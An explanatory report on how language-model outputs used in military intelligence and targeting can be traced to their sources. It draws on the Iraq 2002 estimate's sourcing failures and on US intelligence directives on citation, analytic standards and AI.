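# Traceability of language-model outputs in intelligence and targeting

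## What it means to trace a language model's output in intelligence and targeting

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in response to requests. Militaries and intelligence agencies use them to summarise reports, answer analysts' questions and help choose targets. Traceability is the ability to follow a statement in a model's output back to the evidence, software and people that produced it, and forward to the decision it informed. An analyst who reads that a building is a barracks needs to trace that statement to its origins before relying on it. An investigator examining an attack on the building needs to know both where the statement came from and what decisions it informed.

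The US Department of Defense presents its AI mainly as decision support, meaning software that gathers information and suggests options while a person makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists intelligence data analysis among the department's uses and notes that the department's strategy documents leave decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel. The person deciding can guard against a wrong answer only if they can see what it is based on. Otherwise they must either accept the output or redo the work, and few people will redo it under time pressure. People also tend to follow a machine's advice when their own evidence or judgement should overrule it, which is known as automation bias.

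### From a raw report to a finished assessment

In *AI and Expertise*, an article on the CIA's website, Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or inspect its missiles, so they delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service.

The observing is called collection. Case officers recruit people with access, satellites photograph sites, and agencies intercept communications. Staff then transcribe, translate and label the resulting raw reports, such as a recording, an image or an agent's account of a conversation. The material may come with a source descriptor, a short account of the source's quality, such as its access, age and possible bias. Analysts compare the reports, weigh rival explanations, decide how confident they are and draft an assessment, which colleagues and managers review before it goes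 to a policymaker or commander. The assessment can include dissent, a recorded judgement or observation that contradicts the main conclusion.

Intelligence material gets shorter at every step. An hour of intercepted talk may end up as half a sentence, and anyone who reads it needs a way back to the recording. A citation, which points from a statement to the source said to support it, provides part of that path. Provenance, the recorded history of where and when a piece of information began and what people or software have done to it since, provides the rest. A citation lets a reader find a document, but the reader needs provenance to discover that the document is this year's copy of a list someone compiled in 2012. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, notes that provenance is usually stored in metadata attached to the information,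 and that complex systems use graphs to record each processing step.

### From a place to a target

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), which sets out American targeting doctrine, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the military is considering for action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create specific effects. Because the American definition centers on function, a building whose recorded function is wrong may not be a target.

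The process begins when someone nominates a place for development. Staff open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages in a central repository that holds the intelligence, operational, planning and legal material on that place under one identifying code. They fill the folder in three stages, first identifying the place and describing its function, and eventually adding the detail needed to carry out an attack. A place that meets the standard for the intermediate stage goes on a list of candidates.

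The next step is target validation, which checks before a strike that a proposed target is what the file describes and that the law allows an attack on it. American doctrine divides this work into vetting, in which intelligence agencies help establish what the place is used for, and validation in the narrower sense, in which a board or similar body compares the candidate with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that a commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterised or of having both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies and take attention from the risky cases. The agencies' response also does not limit the commander's authority to attack. A board could therefore apply the law correctly to a file that is wrong about what a building is used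 for.

The no-strike list is a separate safeguard that records protected places such as hospitals and schools. Staff update it continuously, but it may well omit a school that everyone believes is a barracks.

Validated targets are nominated a second time, now for action within a set period. Staff merge the nominations into a draft priority list, which the joint force commander approves. Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, and commanders assign forces. After mission planning and the strike, analysts assess the damage, and their findings inform the next round. In practice the order is looser, since the doctrine allows steps to overlap.

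When a target turns up too late for the planned cycle, staff handle it through dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards of diligence apply, but staff may describe the target in less detail before the attack. They therefore tend to have the least time to look up a source when the target's file is also the least detailed.

Traceability is a familiar idea in this process. The Joint Chiefs want mission planners to receive the reasoning behind a target nomination, because they believe planners do better work when they know why they were given the task.

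### Where a language model can enter

AI already assists with much of this work. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists uses in the targeting cycle that include combining intelligence from many sources, identifying objects and people, comparing courses of action, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. It discusses these uses in connection with the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude. The list covers all kinds of AI, and some of the tasks, such as tracking objects, need no language model.

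In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot about possible military uses and tried out a few. They found summarising, drafting reports, answering questions and translating to be natural uses, and Copilot did well at summarising a handbook and a mission report. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so the weaknesses they found are a poor guide to current models. But Copilot also gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day, and this still matters for tracing. An investigator cannot count on recreating an old answer by asking again, so someone has to have kept the original.

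Each of these uses can lose information. A human or machine translator often has to pick one meaning for an ambiguous word, and the English text doesn't show that there was a choice. Summaries drop qualifications and dates. An analyst who queries a document store instead of reading the documents sees only what the software selected. Ranking determines which of several hundred candidate sites an officer looks at first, and perhaps which ones nobody looks at. A drafted paragraph in a target folder presents solid facts and guesses in the same tone.

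These losses can also accumulate. A model's translation of a recording may go into a model's summary, which an analyst uses to answer a question and then pastes into a folder for the validation board, leaving the board four steps from the recording. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, and analysts are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what it produces.

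### Answering from memory and answering from documents

When a model answers a question with no documents attached, it works from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted as the model processed its training text. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that ordinary tracing fails here because training turns text into a mathematical representation, and by default the parameters hold no link back to the documents. The model may still print a reference, but it generates the reference in the same way as the rest of the answer, and the document may not exist or may be about something else. Researchers are working on ways to connect outputs to training data, but this work requires access to both the parameters and the data, and the major developers keep their data secret.

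In retrieval, by contrast, the software uses the user's question to search a document store and adds the best-matching passages to the request, each with a label, for the model to answer from. The model prints the labels beside the statements they are meant to support. Only an answer from retrieved documents comes with a source to point to, because the system can save exactly what the model received and a reader can open the same text.

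A citation can still mislead if it lacks support or faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. Citation support means that the cited source contains the claim, and citation faithfulness means that the model used the source to reach the claim rather than attaching it afterwards. Suppose a model learned in training that a site was a barracks, wrote that down, and then cited a retrieved record that happens to agree. The record supports the statement, but the citation is unfaithful because the model did not get the answer from the record and might have written the same thing had the record disagreed. Neither test reveals a relevant document that the search never retrieved.

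### Building 14

Suppose a 2012 record in a military database lists Building 14 as a barracks, and an analyst's note from 2019 describes it as a school. In a recent intercept, a caller says "the boys are back in 14", which could mean pupils after a holiday or soldiers after leave. An officer asks a language model what the building is, and the model answers, "Building 14 is a barracks."

The conflict between the record and the note could have lasted for years without anyone being careless. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), since replaced by later versions, allowed only accounts with the right code to create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the shared intelligence database. Other users with the necessary permissions could send a change request to the responsible organisation. The 2019 analyst might therefore have written a correct note, and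 even sent a request, without the record being changed. Old data can have serious consequences. RUSI attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to what appears to have been faulty historical data.

The model could have reached its answer in very different ways. The search may have found only the 2012 record, because the note gives map coordinates instead of the name "Building 14". It may have found all three documents, and the model favoured the one in official format. An earlier translation may have changed "boys" to "men", making the intercept look like confirmation. Or the model may have answered from its training data. The officer sees the same sentence in every case, but one case might require a better search and another a new translation.

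Before acting on the answer, a reader must be able to find out:

- Which sources the model received, which it cited, and whether they are independent. Ten reports that all copy the 2012 record amount to one source.
- How old the information is. What counts is when somebody last observed the building, and a file exported this morning can carry an observation from 2012.
- What contradicts the answer. Here that is the 2019 note, while the intercept fits either reading. An answer that cites only the 2012 record has an accurate citation and leaves out the dissent.
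- Which model and version answered, and what exactly the officer asked. "What is Building 14?" leaves the matter open in a way that "Confirm that Building 14 is a barracks" does not.
- Who checked the answer, when, and against what. Someone who opened the 2012 record has checked the citation, which is a long way from checking the building.

An investigator will have the same questions months later, when the officer may have moved on and the software may have changed. To answer them, the investigator needs an audit log, a lasting, tamper-evident record of the requests a system received, the material it used, the answers it gave and the people who acted on them. The investigator can also use the log to trace forward from the answer about Building 14 to the target folder that repeated it and the commander who approved the strike.

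Public evidence on how well any of this works comes from written standards, reports on systems in use, case reports of strikes that went wrong, experiments on people and tests of models. Standards state what an organisation requires of its staff, which may differ from what the staff do. Experiments and model tests produce measurements, but mostly use participants and documents far removed from real operations. For classified systems, the public depends heavily on unnamed officials, company demonstrations and leaks, and the people behind each have their own reasons for disclosing some things and omitting others. Even the rules can be hard to obtain. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to that year's 230-page targeting manual and its warning that careless target development can do strategic damage. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t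 say why its targeting manual was released online* reported that the Pentagon was not sure how the document had ended up online. Ten years later, RUSI could not establish how much human oversight the AI-enabled parts of US targeting in Iran had received.

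## The sourcing standards for human analysts and the Iraq estimate of 2002

The main American rules on how intelligence analysts cite their sources date from 2007 and were written largely in response to a mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. In October 2002, five months before the US-led invasion, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate giving their joint view that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s and had not restarted the nuclear work.

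Two inquiries compared the estimate with the evidence behind it. For the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), staff first read about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports to see how analysts had reached each conclusion. They then made almost 100 further requests, received another 30,000 pages and interviewed more than 200 people. The committee found that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying reports, according to PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, known as the WMD Commission, followed in 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, gives the fullest account of how particular source reports and doubts passed through the agencies.

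### One source and about a hundred reports

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons depended largely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed the results of its interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but would not let Americans question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports. Its human-intelligence branch did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth. Officers there saw their job as passing on information and thought that analysts should judge his credibility. The analysts assessed his story, which they found detailed and technically plausible, more than his reliability as a source.

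The estimate attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Three people besides Curveball had mentioned such plants, but each had supplied a single report, and the DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator. The estimate also described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies deemed credible. This apparently meant only that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a lay reader would take "credible" as a judgement of his general reliability. The WMD Commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily brief, where a run of articles on one topic could look like mounting confirmation even when they all relied on the same source.

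The wording became firmer while the main source stayed the same. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to make at least three biological agents. In September 2002 CIA director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The estimate a few weeks later stated with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

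Satellite images contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the route he said the trailers took through one site. Analysts set the images aside because they didn't fit the rest of his account, and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

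The case of the known fabricator shows a different weakness. In May 2002 the DIA issued a notice that he was unreliable, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from him, which its text did not always reveal. By July his claim was back in finished intelligence, and it later went into the estimate and then into Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended both coordination meetings for the speech but did not realise that the information being discussed came from the fabricator.

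The DIA later began attaching such notices to the reports themselves. But the commission found in 2005 that the agencies still had no electronic way to track which sources had gone into a finished paper, so when they withdrew a report, they might be unable to find all the papers that relied on it.

### The disagreement over the aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement was based mainly on the agencies' discovery in 2001 that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium-alloy tubes. The CIA and DIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought them poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy, and both were right. The tubes had the same dimensions and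 material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

The estimate recorded dissents from both the State and Energy departments. Both rejected the tubes as evidence, but only State rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Energy accepted that conclusion on other grounds, including reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. A summary that counts only disagreement with the conclusion would therefore show one dissenter and omit Energy's objection to the tubes, even though they were the main piece of evidence and Energy was the department best qualified to judge them.

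A CIA paper written before the estimate mentioned the disagreement but presented it unevenly. The paper attributed the rocket explanation to "some" in the intelligence agencies, and the opposing view to an army intelligence centre, which it described as the "national experts on conventional military systems". The centre had found rockets "highly unlikely", but its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. When a CIA officer proposed obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it held that the tubes were for centrifuges.

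### Caveats lost on the way to readers

Doubts about Curveball also weakened as officials passed them to their superiors. In December 2002 a manager in the CIA's operations directorate wrote that her colleagues had been unable to vet him and knew very little about him. At a meeting on 19 December she argued against relying on his information, and a weapons analyst argued just as strongly for it. The next day an aide to the CIA's deputy director drafted a summary that opened with the case for believing Curveball. The aide noted only further down that the foreign service might be lowering its opinion of him.

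The WMD Commission concluded that criticism became less pointed as officials wrote it down and passed it up the chain of command. It found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts to Powell, who spent several days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. The commission could not establish exactly where the warnings stopped. One division chief recalled warning Tenet's deputy at a meeting and Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. The deputy did not remember the meeting, and Tenet said Curveball was not discussed on the call.

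In the same month as the estimate, the CIA published an unclassified white paper that was even more confident. It dropped phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess". An article republished by the Global Policy Forum compares the two texts. "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents became a flat statement that Baghdad had begun it, and the white paper left out an admission that the agencies had little specific information about the stockpile. The Senate committee concluded that the white paper misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported that officials told the committee's staff they had cut the phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper was to represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. The white paper also omitted dissents, according to the National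 Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents.

Later documents also omitted dissents. The State Department had objected to the claim about African uranium, but a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration left out the objection, according to Arms Control Today's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. In 2008, the Senate committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence of the time and found that the intelligence did not support several specific claims about Iraq's weapons, as Crail reported in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. A careful estimate alone would not have prevented such claims, since policymakers can also drop caveats.

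### The reform act and Directive 203

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, between the two inquiries' reports. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies, with an office known as ODNI. According to ODNI, the act also required the office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all available sources and consistent with good tradecraft (the profession's working methods). These requirements became the five analytic standards of Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in June 2007.

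*Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, a 2026 history by Marchio, traces many of the reforms to experiments of the 1970s that the agencies had since abandoned. Marchio worked as an evaluator at ODNI and led a rewrite of Directive 203 in 2014.

The present text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. Analysts must work objectively, which includes examining their own assumptions and considering contrary information. They must keep political preferences out of their judgements, deliver in time for readers to act, draw on all relevant intelligence and point out important gaps. The fifth standard is to follow nine tradecraft standards:

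1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods.
2. Express the uncertainty of major judgements and explain what causes it.
3. Distinguish intelligence information from assumptions and judgements.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.
5. Make the work relevant to its readers and address the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically, and acknowledge significant contrary information.
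7. Explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports, and tell readers about significant differences between agencies.
8. Make the most accurate judgement possible, without avoiding hard questions for fear of being wrong.
9. Use effective visual material where appropriate.

Several of these standards match failings of 2002. The third asks analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on and to explain what follows if it is false. In the tubes case, the assumption was that Iraq was already rebuilding its programme. The seventh would have required analysts to explain why their judgment had changed from Iraq "could have" biological weapons to Iraq "has" them. The sixth covers evidence such as the wall. However, most of the guidance uses the word "should", and the directive lets agencies adjust the standards to a report's purpose, sources, deadline and readers.

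The rule on probability is stricter. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range:

| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
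| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst could write that Building 14, the disputed site in the earlier example, is likely a barracks, and then state in another sentence that confidence is low because the only supporting record dates from 2012. The directive doesn't allow analysts to combine the two in one sentence, because a reader could easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability". The scale makes the wording of likelihood consistent, but it doesn't help an analyst choose the right term.

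Directive 203 also establishes an analytic ombuds, a senior official at ODNI who holds no other post there. Analysts can report bias, political pressure or poor tradecraft in confidence to the ombuds, who can advise, arbitrate or open an inquiry. Staff of other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those would not protect their confidentiality. The service is for analysts, but the CIA manager who argued against Curveball worked in operations.

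### What Directive 206 requires of a citation

In its chapter on reform, the WMD Commission's *Analysis* recommended citations in all finished intelligence so that readers could check particular statements, with links to the raw reports where security allowed. Analysts generally already listed their sources for internal reviewers, so the change was mainly to show them to readers. The commission expected some analysts to object that readers would use the sources to do their own analysis. It replied that readers should be able to question a judgement and analysts should be able to defend it.

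Directive 206, on sourcing, followed in October 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, replaced it in 2015. Analysts must add a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, each time they name a source in the text or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote gives:

- the originator, author or publisher, and the title
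- an identifier that lets a reader find the exact source
- the date of issue or posting, and the page number where there is one
- the classification of the endnote, of the extracted information and of the whole source
- a source descriptor, unless the main text already has one.

The date in this list is the date of publication, which can be years later than the observation. The descriptor is meant to show when information is much older or newer than the document that contains it. Analysts also use it to describe a source's access, motives, possible bias, expertise or exposure to deception. For intelligence sources, they must take the descriptor from the source document and explain any substantial change. Later analysts can therefore repeat a poor description from the original document. If the DIA had described Curveball only as credible, a later analyst could have copied the word and met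 the rule.

An endnote should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. The 2007 version included a blunter rule that analysts should not cite finished intelligence as evidence for assertions of fact (quoted in emptywheel's blog post on the directive, *The IC's New Sourcing Rules*, 2007). The 2015 text omits that sentence, but the preference for original sources has much the same purpose. An analyst writing about Building 14 should cite the observation behind the 2012 record if it is available, rather than a later summary that repeats it. Citing the original also helps prevent copies of one report from being mistaken for separate sources, provided that each copy shows where it came from.

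The citation rules are weaker for contrary evidence. Directive 206 requires analysts to cite only the sources on which their analysis depends, so an analyst who reads the 2019 note calling Building 14 a school and rejects it need not cite it. The note would naturally belong in the source summary statement, a short assessment of all the sources together. This statement should identify the most important sources, describe the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set, and name the sources that corroborate or conflict with one another. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them. A report can therefore have an endnote for every claim without telling its reader about the conflict, although its author would be neglecting Directive 203's guidance on contrary information.

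Directive 206 also covers sources that may change or vanish, such as web pages, phone conversations and chat transcripts. The agency producing the report must keep a record of them for at least one year. If the report's judgements are meant to hold for a fixed period, the agency keeps the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. Other laws may require it to keep the record longer. One year is short for an investigation. When the Senate committee opened its formal review in June 2003, the first Curveball reports were already more than three years old.

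Another provision allows an agency to send out a report without sources when there is no time to add them, for example in a crisis or in urgent or unit-level military operations. The agency must then reissue the report with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Staff usually complete dynamic targeting within a day, so the endnotes could arrive weeks after a strike, too late to help the officer who had to decide, though they would still help an investigator.

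Neither directive tells an agency to warn readers when it withdraws a source they have relied on. The required identifiers should make affected reports easier to find, since agencies must keep the full versions and deposit copies in a shared library, but someone still has to run the search and contact the readers.

### Which outputs the rules cover

Directive 206 sets sourcing rules for only some disseminated analytic products. It defines a disseminated analytic product as one that an agency's analysts created, that the agency reviewed or validated, and that it sent to readers outside the agency, and it expressly includes databases and interactive publications. The sourcing rules apply only to "covered" products. These must belong to a type that the agencies nominate and ODNI enters on a central list, and they must convey analytic assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic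 reports or public information.

A target database is therefore outside the rules unless an agency has nominated it, which the definition would allow but the directive does not require. The directive also counts a single data record as a source that analysts may cite. An analyst can therefore cite the 2012 record for Building 14 in a compliant report even though the record has no citations. A reader who follows the endnote will find the record but may be unable to trace where its information came from.

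A chat answer is further from the definition. If an officer asks a model about Building 14 and reads the reply on screen, the reply falls outside Directive 206, however much it influences the officer, because nobody has reviewed it or sent it to another agency as a finished product. If an analyst uses the reply in a covered report, however, the report needs endnotes, and the analyst should cite the original documents behind the reply. An agency could perhaps also nominate a chat tool as an interactive publication, but it would then have to explain what reviewing the tool's answers means. The directive mentions chat transcripts only as sources to preserve, and since it dates from 2015, it presumably refers to conversations between people. ODNI can issue further standards under the directive for new kinds of source, and Standard 206-01 now includes rules on citing AI.

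Directive 203 is broader because it covers every analytic product of the intelligence agencies, not just those on a list. But it does not define "analytic product", so an agency could argue either way about whether a chat answer counts as one. Both directives apply to intelligence agencies, so a commander's operations staff, who may use the same software to rank targets, would need equivalent rules from the military.

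The rules also give the public little help. Agencies must remove sourcing information from covered products before releasing them publicly. Directive 203 would now direct analysts to keep judgements distinct from facts in a public version, but officials could still say, as they did in 2002, that a white paper represents the views of the government as a whole.

### British standards and NATO grades

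Britain reformed its system after the Butler review of 2004, its own inquiry into the Iraq intelligence. CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), a report on a conference that ODNI sponsored, describes the result. The government created a professional head of intelligence assessment to advise on methods, training and gaps in analysis. By 2018 this office had agreed common analytical standards with about a dozen organisations, which employed roughly 1,200 analysts. Boards of senior analysts review finished reports against the standards and give feedback to the analysts who wrote them and to their organisations. The British system started from a single paragraph of government policy and depends more on the organisations' agreement than the American system, which is based on legislation.

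Australian officials at the conference described another approach to keeping records. Their final reports don't necessarily show all the background work, but the digital material and the process behind the analysis remain available for audit for years. Their reports may therefore give readers less detail than American ones, though an investigator may find more in the archive.

NATO forces commonly grade intelligence with a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean there is no basis for a judgement. An analyst might have graded a Curveball report F3, for possibly true information from a source of unknown reliability. This would have separated the reliability of the source from the likely truth of the information, which the estimate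 combined in the word "credible".

The grades are quick to read and easy to copy between documents, which suits military work, but they leave out the reasons behind them. A reader cannot tell from F3 that a foreign service had kept Americans from questioning the source, or from B2 that an observation is fourteen years old. A grade of 1 depends on the confirming sources being independent, and the fabricator's report once seemed to confirm Curveball's. An American source descriptor can explain such things in words, if the analyst knows them and includes them.

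### How well analysts comply

The public evidence on compliance consists mostly of descriptions of the checks. Directive 203 requires every agency to evaluate its own reports against the standards and send ODNI an annual account. ODNI says it also evaluates hundreds of finished products from all the agencies, surveys analysts and interviews senior readers. Its public description of this work includes no scores, so an outsider cannot tell how often analysts omit a descriptor or a conflicting source.

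CENTRA Technology's conference report records impressions from people who know the system but gives no figures to support them. American evaluators had scored hundreds of products over more than a decade, and some people in the agencies feared that the standards had become a box-checking exercise. Others thought the standards might hinder critical thinking. Managers often rewarded analysts for the number of reports they published, which gave analysts little reason to spend time tracing a claim to its origin. The agencies also disagreed about whether reports should include source summaries at all. The conference took place in February 2020, before language models were in common use.

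Even good scores would leave some doubt about a report's quality. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compares three tests agencies have used and finds none of them perfect: whether a report met tradecraft standards, whether it proved accurate and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observed in 2004 that skilful analysis can turn out completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. The scorecards researchers have since built on Directive 203 face the same difficulty.

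Checking whether a source supports a statement takes more work, because someone has to read the source. The Senate staff spent about a year doing this for the Iraq estimate. ODNI's public account describes no comparable review of reports written under the directives.

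## Rules on citing AI and on verifying targets

When ODNI reissued its sourcing rules, Directive 206, in 2015, it included instructions for citing a report, a data record or a phone call, but none for citing an AI system. It added instructions for AI in December 2024 with Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which applies the directive to public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence (intelligence derived only from those two). A 2017 version of the standard, which ODNI never published, did not mention AI. The 2024 version is unclassified, and Federal News Network reported that it covers generative AI, the family of systems that includes language models.

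The intelligence rules contain a good deal about what to tell a reader but little about strikes. Military targeting has separate rules. The law of war and military doctrine require people to check a target, but they don't specify what a machine-written paragraph in the target's folder should show about its sources.

### What an analyst records about an AI tool

Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, lists what analysts should document under the standard: the tool's name, the model version and relevant settings, the origin of the training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of a tool's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of what it should have found that it did find. Both measures suit software that looks for vehicles in satellite images, because someone can count the vehicles. They are poorly suited to a question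 about Building 14, because a model's average score on test questions is weak evidence that its answer about one building is correct.

Pangea Research notes in a commentary on the standard that a summary written by generative AI can change with the model version, the wording of the request and any standing instructions from the operator. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's article for the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for such a tool. The descriptor names a fictional platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. It shows what the analyst requested, but not which articles, if any, the model used.

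The standard does not cover every intelligence product, although Mason presents it as doing so. Directive 206 uses the narrower categories of disseminated and covered products, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The requirements also vary by product, according to Pangea Research. A full assessment needs citations with source descriptors, a daily media summary only has to identify where each item came from, and an internal reference database needs good metadata but no formal citations. The standard does not cover an answer that an officer only reads on screen.

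The standard is also limited in subject matter. A retired army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts told Federal News Network that it applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reports, so an analyst would use it to cite a news article in a mostly secret assessment. It doesn't clearly cover how to cite a model that has read only secret documents, as in the Building 14 case, though an analyst could sensibly use the same format.

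The standard keeps Directive 206's one-year minimum for preserving sources that change rapidly, which should include a model's answers. Jason Barrett, ODNI's open-source executive, called the standard "the first of several updates" in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

### When the model is not the source

The standard treats an AI tool as a source. Pangea Research defends this by comparing the tool's training data to a human informant's access, its accuracy rate to the informant's reliability, and its known failures to the informant's limitations.

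The comparison holds for software that detects a vehicle in an image, because the software produces a new observation, but not when a model answers from retrieved documents. An informant who reports that soldiers sleep in Building 14 may have seen them, while a model that gives the same answer from the 2012 record adds no new observation. If an analyst cites both the record and the model, readers may count one source as two. The wording of the Iraq estimate encouraged the same mistake.

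The standard's rule on commercial data offers a better pattern. Commercial providers often collect and resell data that others created, and each transfer can remove context or add errors. When the provider is not the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the data, where it is hosted, and any changes or additions. ODNI's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) also directs agencies to make reasonable efforts to find the original source of commercial data and how it was generated and combined. A language model that summarises documents is also an intermediary. Its summary is a change to the original data, so readers need to know both the originals and the change.

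On this approach, an analyst who used a model to write about Building 14 would cite the documents as evidence and the model as the tool that processed them:

| Entry | What it would record | Rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 record | Database, record number, date and classification, with a warning that the record gives no date of observation | Directive 206 |
| 2019 note | Author's office, date and classification, with a descriptor saying that it calls the site a school | Directive 206 if the analysis depends on it; otherwise Directive 203's guidance on contrary information |
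| Recent intercept | Date, original wording and translator, with a note that "the boys" could be pupils or soldiers | Directive 206 |
| Language model | Name, version, date, settings and the exact question | Standard 206-01, or its format borrowed for secret material |
| Search results | Every document that the software gave the model, including those the answer ignored | No specific citation rule |

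The last row matters most for finding out what went wrong, because only a list of what the search returned will show whether it missed the 2019 note. The table also assumes that the analyst looked for the note, since a citation generated from the model's answer alone would contain only the 2012 record.

When the model answers from its training, the analyst has no documents to list. The analyst can cite the model to show that it gave the answer, but the answer is only a lead to follow up and is no better evidence about the building than an unsigned remark.

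### Directive 505 and the notice that AI was involved

Standard 206-01 covers citations in reports, while ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the AI systems themselves and comes closer to requiring the missing list of documents. It requires agencies to maintain "data traceability" between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, agencies must also design and deploy AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, and ODNI has since made technical amendments.

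The directive's phrase about practicability leaves agencies a lot of discretion. It does not distinguish between saving the passages that a retrieval system gives a model and tracing an answer to a commercial model's training data. Saving the passages is ordinary software engineering, so an agency would have trouble calling it impracticable. It could more easily make that claim about tracing an answer to training data.

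The directive requires that recipients be told when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" data, for example by a watermark, unless operations, security or the protection of sources prevents it. It sets no common design for the mark and no threshold for substantial influence. An agency could decide that a model had no substantial influence on a result if it only chose which documents the analyst read, even though it left out the 2019 note. A mark on the whole document also does not show which sentences came from a machine or what evidence supports them. The mark must also stay with the text when it is copied into a target folder. In the Iraq case, the DIA's warning about the fabricator failed because staff had stored it apart from his report.

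Other provisions would help an investigator. Agencies must be able to audit their AI for performance and compliance, must do so periodically, and must let their own staff review and verify the results. The head of AI for the intelligence agencies must set up a central registry of models, and each agency must register every model it uses. The directive calls this tracking AI provenance, but provenance here means the history of the model. An investigator could identify exactly which model answered the officer without knowing what material the model had processed.

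A classification rule could make tracing harder. If a system might reveal classified material it has processed, its output takes the highest classification of anything it has processed, unless established guidance justifies a different marking. An officer allowed to open the 2012 record might therefore not be allowed to read an answer based on it.

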